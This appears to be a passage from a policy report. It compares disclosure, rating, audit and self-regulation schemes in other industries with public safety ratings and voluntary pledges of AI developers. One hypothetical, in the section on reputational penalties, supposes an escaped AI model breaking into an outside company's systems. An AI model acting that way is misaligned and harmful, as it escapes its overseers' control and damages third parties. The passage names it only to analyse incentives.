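Ho and colleagues then applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. They found about the same effect as in Los Angeles, even though none of those counties had changed its grading. Jin and Leslie had also used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. Their model wrongly treated these disorders as following the same trend as food poisoning outside Los Angeles, where they rose while food poisoning fell. When Ho and colleagues corrected this error and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect was about zero. When they used the whole state, a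 smaller effect remained, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They acknowledge that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the grade cards may have improved hygiene there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible because illness had been falling since 1994 across a region of 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, yet the effect in the original model appears in the first quarter of 1998 and is just as strong in the other counties.

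The outbreak is the better explanation, though it does not prove that the cards had no effect on health. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that even a true 20% reduction would be hard to detect, because the numbers vary so much by chance. Serious AI incidents are rarer than food poisoning, so a grading scheme for developers could run for many years before anyone knew whether it had prevented any.

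Nobody has overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades did give restaurants a reason to seek an A. But so many earned one that diners could no longer use the grades to choose among most restaurants. The share with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

Warnings about the worst performers may work better than grades for everyone. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment that researchers ran with San Francisco and Yelp, a review website. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut diners' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to restaurants with higher scores. An alert shown only on low scorers' pages cut those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another. A bank choosing an AI developer might give more weight to a warning about one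 company than to a B grade among several As and Bs.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things the state's data do not include.

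Suppose 100 patients at a hospital need a bypass. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 2% of them will die after surgery. The other 20 are frail in ways that don't show up in the data, and 15% of them will die with surgery and 25% without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, 4.6 patients die on average and its published death rate is 4.6%. If it turns away the frail patients, its published rate falls to 2%, but 6.6 patients die on average.

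Early studies looked only at patients who had surgery, and found that report cards had greatly improved care. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also studied elderly people who had a heart attack, whether or not they had an operation. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on do not affect who is in this second group. The study compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994, and used each patient's hospital costs in the previous year to measure how ill the patient already was.

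Between 1990 and 1994, this measure fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states and barely changed elsewhere. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states, so the population at risk had not become healthier. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypasses.

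Deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point, which would have looked like a success on a report card. But among heart-attack patients who had also been in hospital the year before, report cards raised the rate of readmission for heart failure by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the rate of further heart attacks by roughly half a point, from 5.5%. Healthier patients had more bypasses but gained little from them. Hospital costs rose by 3% to 4%, though the increase was not statistically significant when the two states were compared only with nearby ones.

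One clear benefit of report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured only the first few years, and that surgeons might improve later. But in those years the report cards changed surgeons' behaviour a great deal, and on balance for the worse.

A rating of AI developers could have the same flaw if it counted only harm involving each company's own customers, because a developer could improve its rating by turning away risky customers. Anyone judging whether the ratings worked would need to count AI-assisted attacks across the whole industry, just as Dranove and colleagues counted all heart-attack patients. That total would not show which developers were responsible for any improvement.

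### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987 American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The figures are published in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting requirement doesn't limit releases, so it is a good test of the idea that the state can require honest figures and rely on public pressure to reduce pollution.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989, after allowing for general market movements. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

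Market-based proposals for AI are meant to produce this same sequence, but the two studies do not show that investors cared about the factories' neighbours. Investors may have expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter regulation. Managers who expected the same things had a reason to cut emissions whatever happened to the share price. Later reactions were inconsistent. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* found that investors in electric utilities rewarded falling emissions but did not punish rising ones, while investors in chemical companies did the opposite.

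Neighbours have a more direct interest in the figures, and they can move house or complain. Earlier research had found that the inventory did not influence households, but Sanders found that additional data changed their beliefs about local pollution. People who learn about a danger still have to bear the cost of escaping it, and moving would not protect them from many AI risks.

Reported releases of pollutants fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*. Many people credit disclosure for the decline, but Bui notes that the existing evidence came mainly from studies of share prices. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so some of the decline might have happened without disclosure.

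Some of the reported reductions in pollution may not have happened. Factories supply their own figures, often from estimates, so a plant can report less pollution after changing only its method of calculation. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that factories reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had patterns of digits that suggested inaccurate reporting. An AI developer could likewise halve its reported near misses by defining them more narrowly. Outsiders have no equivalent of an air monitor to check the developer's count, so access to its internal records is more important.

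### Raters who disagree

Sustainability ratings go further than the toxics inventory by combining many measures into one grade. Investors use them to judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as carbon emissions, treatment of workers and the independence of the board. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six major providers. Correlations between pairs of providers ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, by comparison, have a correlation above 0.9. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that two raters will disagree about which of two companies is better almost a third of the time, compared with half the time if they rated companies at random.

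Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Measurement accounted for 56% of it. For example, one rater might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Scope accounted for 38%, because raters cover different subjects. One might include political lobbying while another ignores it. The weights raters gave to each subject accounted for the remaining 6%.

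An investor who dislikes a rater's weights can recalculate the grade if the rater publishes the components. Disagreements over how to measure a component are harder to resolve. Suppose two firms rate Larkfield's protection against theft, one by reading its security policies and the other by trying to break in. If the first gives it an A and the second a D, changing the weights won't reconcile the grades, and a customer has to know which method deserves more trust.

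The study also found that raters who thought well of a company in one category tended to score it well in others. A developer that publishes a lot of safety research might therefore receive undeserved credit for its security.

Disagreement among raters weakens the incentive to improve. If Larkfield spends $20 million on better security and only one of six raters notices, few investors will respond. Larkfield can also advertise whichever grade is most flattering. But forcing raters to use a single method would make the grade easier to game. It would be better to standardise the underlying facts, such as how many people can copy a model, and let raters judge them differently. Berg and colleagues compared ratings with one another and did not test whether any of them made companies behave better.

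### Who gets hurt, and how much reputation a company loses

All these cases involve someone reacting to a grade or a figure. Other researchers have measured how much a company loses when outsiders discover serious misconduct. When the news breaks, its share price usually falls, and the fall has several possible causes. Researchers subtract the parts they can explain and treat the remainder as the reputational penalty:

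reputational penalty = total loss of value − correction of false accounts − fines and damages

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) applied this method to 585 American companies that regulators pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. On average, a company whose false accounts had inflated its market value by $100 million lost that $100 million when the truth came out, plus about $308 million more. Fines and lawsuits accounted for only $36 million of the additional loss. The remaining $270 million or so was lost reputation, as investors demanded better terms and customers and suppliers became warier. Across the sample, reputational losses were more than seven times the legal penalties.

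The remainder is an imperfect measure, since it includes everything the researchers could not otherwise explain. Investors may have learned, for instance, that the managers were incompetent as well as dishonest. The sample also includes only companies that a regulator had caught. The market imposed most of the penalty, but it often relied on the state to establish that something was wrong.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined 478 environmental violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell by about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties, leaving little or no reputational penalty.

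The proposed explanation is that markets punish harm to a company's trading partners much more than harm to strangers. An investor deceived about profits will doubt the next set of accounts, and a customer who bought a faulty product will go elsewhere. But a customer who buys petrol from a polluting refinery gets the same petrol as before. The victims live downwind and may have no business with the company to withdraw. Klein and Leffler's theory suggests the same, since the neighbours pay no trust premium for the company to lose.

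Other differences between the two samples may explain part of the gap. Accounting fraud casts doubt on every figure a company publishes, whereas investors may learn little new about a chemical plant from a spill. Some of the environmental violations were probably minor. The studies also measure average losses to shareholders, so they do not rule out boycotts that hurt particular companies. Even so, the contrast fits the economic theory well and is the best available evidence on how markets treat harm to outsiders.

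If the pattern holds for AI, concern for reputation should do the most to prevent leaked customer data, unreliable answers and agents that damage a client's systems. It should do much less to prevent criminals from using a model to defraud strangers or attack a hospital. At the ratio found for accounting fraud, a developer that paid a $50 million legal penalty would also lose about $375 million from damage to its reputation. At the ratio for pollution, it would lose almost nothing beyond the penalty, so the courts would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

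Harm to customers and harm to strangers are harder to separate in AI than in oil refining. If an escaped model breaks into an outside company's systems, it harms that company, but customers also learn that the developer has weak controls over a product they use. A developer's staff may resign over harm to strangers. A large enough catastrophe would hurt customers too, although buying elsewhere would be of little use by then.

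Publishing specific safety claims could put more of a developer's reputation at stake, because a false claim would resemble accounting fraud. If Larkfield told investors and customers that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, and an auditor discovered that it had not, the company would have deceived its own trading partners. Even those who cared nothing about the potential victims would have reason to doubt its other statements, including its accounts. Markets could therefore punish the lie heavily, even where they would barely punish the danger itself. Larkfield could still avoid that penalty by making vague claims or admitting that it had not run the test.

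## Auditors, rating agencies and industry self-policing in other industries

Investors can punish a false claim only after somebody exposes it. For company accounts, that is mainly the auditor's job. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, did that job so badly at the energy company Enron that Congress changed the law.

### How Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts

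Enron used partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to keep losses out of its accounts. Suppose Enron owned $100 million of shares in another company. A partnership would promise to cover any fall in their value. If the shares fell to $60 million, the partnership would owe Enron $40 million, so Enron would report no loss. But the partnership's main asset was stock that Enron had supplied, so Enron was in effect insuring itself.

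After the scandal broke, a committee of Enron's board investigated these deals and published *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002). The deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in about a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Andersen had collected $5.7 million in fees for advice on accounting for the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), so it was auditing its own advice. An internal Andersen email in February 2001 suggested that the firm had doubts about Enron's disclosures. A week later, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the disclosures were adequate. The committee was supposed to keep the auditor independent of Enron's managers, but it relied on the auditor to tell it about problems.

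In its reply, Andersen (2002) blamed Enron's executives and board, who had created the partnerships and funded them with company stock. That was true, but it doesn't explain why Andersen approved the way Enron reported the partnerships.

Enron's shares fell from $90 in August 2000 to 26 cents in November 2001, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Enron's auditor, Andersen, then admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents (U.S. House of Representatives, 2002). Clients left, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

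Andersen suffered about as large a reputational penalty as a company can, yet fear of that penalty did not make it refuse to approve Enron's accounts. One likely reason is that the partners who handled Enron gained the most from keeping the client, while partners worldwide shared the loss. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue, so a rule that no client may provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income would not have prevented this failure. For AI auditors, such a limit would also have to apply to the office or team that does the audit.

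### What the 2002 law changed

The Congressional Research Service (2002) identified Andersen's extensive consulting work for Enron as a possible threat to the auditor's independence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It gave the audit committee, instead of managers, the power to hire and pay the auditor, and it required the lead partner on each audit to step down after five years. It also set a prison term of up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. The Act ended the profession's self-policing by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. But companies still pay their own auditors, so auditors still have a conflict of interest.

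The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion. In 2025 inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits and found this fault in 23% of them, down from 38% in 2024, as Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The four largest firms, which audit companies with about 80% of the US market's value, did better:

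| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty audits, four largest firms | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). A faulty audit does not always mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* counts one restatement of accounts among 312 inspected audits. Inspectors also choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026), so the average audit is probably better than the inspected ones.

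The sudden improvement in 2025 may have come from changes in inspection rather than better audits. The CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It notes that the SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and that audit firms can challenge draft findings in private. Enforcement also slowed. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 cases against auditors before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Inspectors elsewhere reported slightly more faulty audits that year, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

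But the four firms had a rate of 12% as recently as 2020, so the 8% figure could be accurate. Small American firms also improved, from 53% to 32%, so favouritism towards the largest firms can't fully explain the results, though general leniency could. If an overseer of AI auditors reported fewer bad audits, it would be just as hard to tell whether the audits had improved or the overseer had become more lenient. The blog suggests that companies ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final inspection reports. AI developers' customers could ask similar questions, but they wouldn't need to if the overseer published both versions.

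### What happened when borrowers began paying for ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between the two dates to study the effect of the change. It compared both agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so changes in the economy should have affected both ratings alike.

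Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose by about a fifth of a rating category, which closed the gap. They rose only for bonds that probably earned S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. For an average issuer, the increase cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies switched to charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies that charged investors. A paying issuer may share private information, some of it favourable. Jiang and colleagues showed that issuer payment made ratings more favourable, but they did not show that it made ratings less useful. AI developers might likewise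 give more access to an auditor they had chosen, although a law or contract could secure that access without letting them choose.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined whether competition improved ratings by comparing industries in which a third agency, Fitch, grew at different rates. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and the ratings predicted default less well. In one calculation, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. Random ratings would give a figure of about one.

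One explanation that Becker and Milbourn find consistent with their results is that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation. They doubt another explanation, that Fitch grew in industries where defaults were hard to predict, because accounting ratios predicted defaults in the industries where Fitch grew as well as they did elsewhere.

Klein and Leffler's honesty condition shows how this could happen to an AI auditor. Suppose the auditor can earn $2 million by passing a careless developer, while its reputation brings in an extra $1 million a year. If it values next year's dollar at 80 cents, that future income is worth $4 million today, and a 50% chance of losing it through exposure keeps the auditor honest. If new competitors halve the extra income, the auditor will pass the careless developer unless exposure is certain.

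The evidence on how competition affects credit ratings is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after allowing for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied government bonds from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

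As late as June 2007, S&P said that reputation mattered more to it than revenue. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that after the company went public, it put revenue and market share first.

A market for AI audits could be more vulnerable than the market for ratings, because auditors would compete for a few very large clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, though assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat trial, would prevent this more directly.

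### Why some factory auditors report more violations

Clothing and electronics brands hire private auditors to check how their suppliers treat workers, because a scandal at a supplier can hurt the brand. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when they had inspected that factory before. Teams with less training or experience also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

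These auditors were not assigned at random, so a brand may have paid for audits at the factories it already suspected. The study also counted reported violations rather than actual ones. Even so, the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, and the other findings suggest that audit results depend partly on who conducts the audit, even when the auditors are honest. The finding about repeat visits counts against long assignments, which would otherwise suit AI audits. A compromise would be to keep the same firm but replace part of its team each year.

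### The chemical industry's promises without penalties

An industry can also police itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched a self-policing programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

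According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the six codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

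Supporters expected companies to learn from one another and embarrass the laggards. King and Lenox saw that the programme could also hide poor performance, because careless companies could claim the same membership as careful ones. They found that members cut pollution more slowly than non-members in one analysis, and found no significant difference in another.

But companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Political pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead the company to join but would have no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana. The researchers could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to estimate how membership affected pollution at each one.

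On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7% to 9%, cancelling more than a year of the industry's normal improvement. The results rely on companies' own pollution figures and use the number of employees as a rough measure of output. They cover the programme before it introduced outside certification in 2002. The industry replied to King and Lenox's research by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

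The threat of a law may change companies' behaviour more than a voluntary code does. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) found that companies reduced toxic releases when membership of conservation groups grew. The researchers used this growth as a sign that stricter regulation was more likely.

### How nuclear operators police one another

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They knew that another accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. A description of INPO published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also says the companies supported it because any one of them could affect all the others.

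INPO sends teams to inspect each plant against detailed performance standards. It also accredits training, analyses accidents and near misses for the whole industry, and helps struggling plants, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO rates each plant but does not publish the ratings.

INPO's ratings put pressure on its members through a meeting that every member's chief executive must attend. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), executives with poorly performing plants must explain to the others what the problems are and how they plan to solve them. One executive said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." The other executives understand the technology and could suffer losses from an accident at another company's plant, unlike diners reading a restaurant's hygiene grade.

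A good rating may also lower insurance rates. A commenter on NukeWorker (2012), an online forum for the industry's workers, listed this among its benefits. That is weak evidence, but the incentive makes sense because an insurer that could see the rating could use it to judge risk.

The NRC's power to close a plant backs up INPO. INPO normally keeps its assessments confidential, but by 2000 it had twice shown them to the NRC, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox. The two bodies can also put pressure on a plant at the same time. After a crane collapse and a fire in 2013, the Arkansas Nuclear One plant had poor ratings from both. It later earned INPO's top score, according to IBEW, an electrical workers' union.

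AI developers would find some of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) model hard to copy. When INPO began, most electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, so sharing in this way would show their weaknesses to rivals. An AI version of INPO might have to send inspectors who work for none of the members and give chief executives only the conclusions. It would also have to attract newcomers. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes how some newcomers to the nuclear industry have remained outside INPO's programmes.

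### Payment, penalties and the state

| Case | Who paid for the review | Who could impose penalties | The state's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's audit | Enron | Clients, the SEC and the courts | Required the audit, but left routine checks on auditors to the profession | Andersen approved accounts that greatly overstated profits |
| US company audits since 2002 | The company, through its audit committee | The PCAOB, the SEC and the courts | Inspects auditors | 23% of inspected audits faulty in 2025, down from 38%, for disputed reasons |
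| Bond ratings since the 1970s | The company issuing the bond | Mainly investors; the government sued after the 2008 crisis | Wrote ratings into financial rules, with little supervision before the crisis | More favourable ratings; studies disagree about accuracy |
| Supplier factories | The brand or the factory | The brand, by taking its orders elsewhere | Varies by country | Fewer reported violations when the factory pays |
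| Responsible Care before 2002 | Members assessed themselves | The trade association, which had expelled nobody | Enforced pollution laws, but not the codes | No reduction in pollution, and possibly an increase |
| INPO | Member companies | Fellow chief executives and the NRC | Licenses plants and can close them | Some weak plants improved; the overall effect is unknown |

Companies paid for their own oversight in almost every case, including that of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so payment alone doesn't explain why some schemes worked and others failed. But INPO's members fund it jointly, and an operator that dislikes its rating can't switch to a more lenient inspector. INPO is also backed by a regulator that can close plants, while the chemical industry's association had no such backing.

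These examples are not a fair sample. Writers return to Enron because it collapsed, while an audit that stops a manager from inflating profits leaves no scandal to study. INPO biases the sample the other way, since people usually cite it as a success. Almost every operator joined it at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group of outsiders to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries. The research on bond ratings, factory audits and Responsible Care compares hundreds or thousands of cases, including ordinary ones, and deserves more weight than Enron or INPO.

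## How AI developers have behaved under ratings and pledges

Since 2023, groups with no power over AI developers have publicly scored them on their safety practices, their openness and their promises to the White House. Nuclear operators, by contrast, discuss their ratings in private, and a regulator can shut a plant that does badly. The AI scores give some early evidence of whether public scoring changes what developers do.

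### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index*. The latest (July 2026) grades nine companies. Staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release and how the company responds to serious incidents. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, supplemented by press reports, standard safety tests and a survey.

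Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade the companies from A+ to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could escape human control. Each expert grades only the areas they know and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the grades to points, with 4 for an A, 2 for a C and 1 for a D. It averages the points within each area, then averages the six areas.

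The table compares the results with those in the July and December editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
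| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The seven companies graded in all three editions averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47. OpenAI's latest grade fell from a C+ to a C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points, and one passage of the 2026 index still gives it a C+. The leaders have improved over a longer period. In the first edition, in late 2024, Anthropic had a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. Of those five, only xAI has a worse grade now.

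Some of these changes may come from the grading. The panel had six members in July 2025, eight in December and seven in 2026, and the institute added indicators each time. Companies can also raise their scores by answering the institute's survey, which is itself an indicator and fills gaps in the evidence. Between the last two editions, Meta started answering the survey and was the only company whose score rose, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell by almost half. The reviewers also had other reasons to change these scores. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, and people reportedly used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell slightly further than xAI's, so changes in survey participation can't account for all the changes in scores.

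The Future of Life Institute's overall grade also gives information sharing as much weight as existential safety. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety and none got more than a D+, whereas Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing. A developer with a poor plan for controlling its models can therefore make up the lost points by publishing more about itself. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

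The raters have their own views on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though a careful company might disagree with that call. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers that release their models openly and let customers add their own safety controls. Mistral has a point that its customers control those safeguards, but other people are left unprotected when customers add none.

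### Scores for openness

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured only what developers tell the public. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions about the data and computing used to build each company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or disclose more, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

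The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but part of the drop in 2025 comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same from 2024, and several became stricter. For example, a developer used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The index also added four companies with low scores. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

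Cooperation with the raters fell more clearly. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs, which ranked third, stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model after disclosing all three the year before.

The rise from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence that a rating can change behaviour, because the questions were the same in both years. Every company the index scored twice disclosed something new, and companies disclosed new information on 16.6 questions on average. Some of the gain came from companies writing down what they already knew, because the researchers had begun asking them for reports instead of searching for the information. Outsiders learned more, but this doesn't show that any model became safer.

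Developers also publish more about their models' abilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models can do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that good ability scores help to sell a model, while a report on its risks could help someone sue the developer. If so, developers will keep withholding the information that matters most to third parties unless a law requires them to disclose it or protects them when they do.

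Ratings also need somebody to maintain them, and a developer can outlast a rating that depends on one person. AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman compared developers' efforts to avert catastrophes, was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute had relied on the site's list of safety research and had to add newer work itself.

### Promises to the White House

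In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen leading AI companies, which included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Apple made the same commitments in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the pledges, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

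A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, but the company may have kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a security team has good reason not to describe its defences. Some companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. High scores are just as hard to interpret, because a company that tested its models before 2023 could score well without changing anything.

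The study blames the design of the pledges, which were vague, set the same terms for very different companies, and provided no way to monitor what companies did. It recommends that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did about each part and which of those actions they would not have taken without it.

### Retreats from promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model is harder to keep, because a developer that stops could lose its lead. Several developers had published safety frameworks that committed them to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped those commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute.

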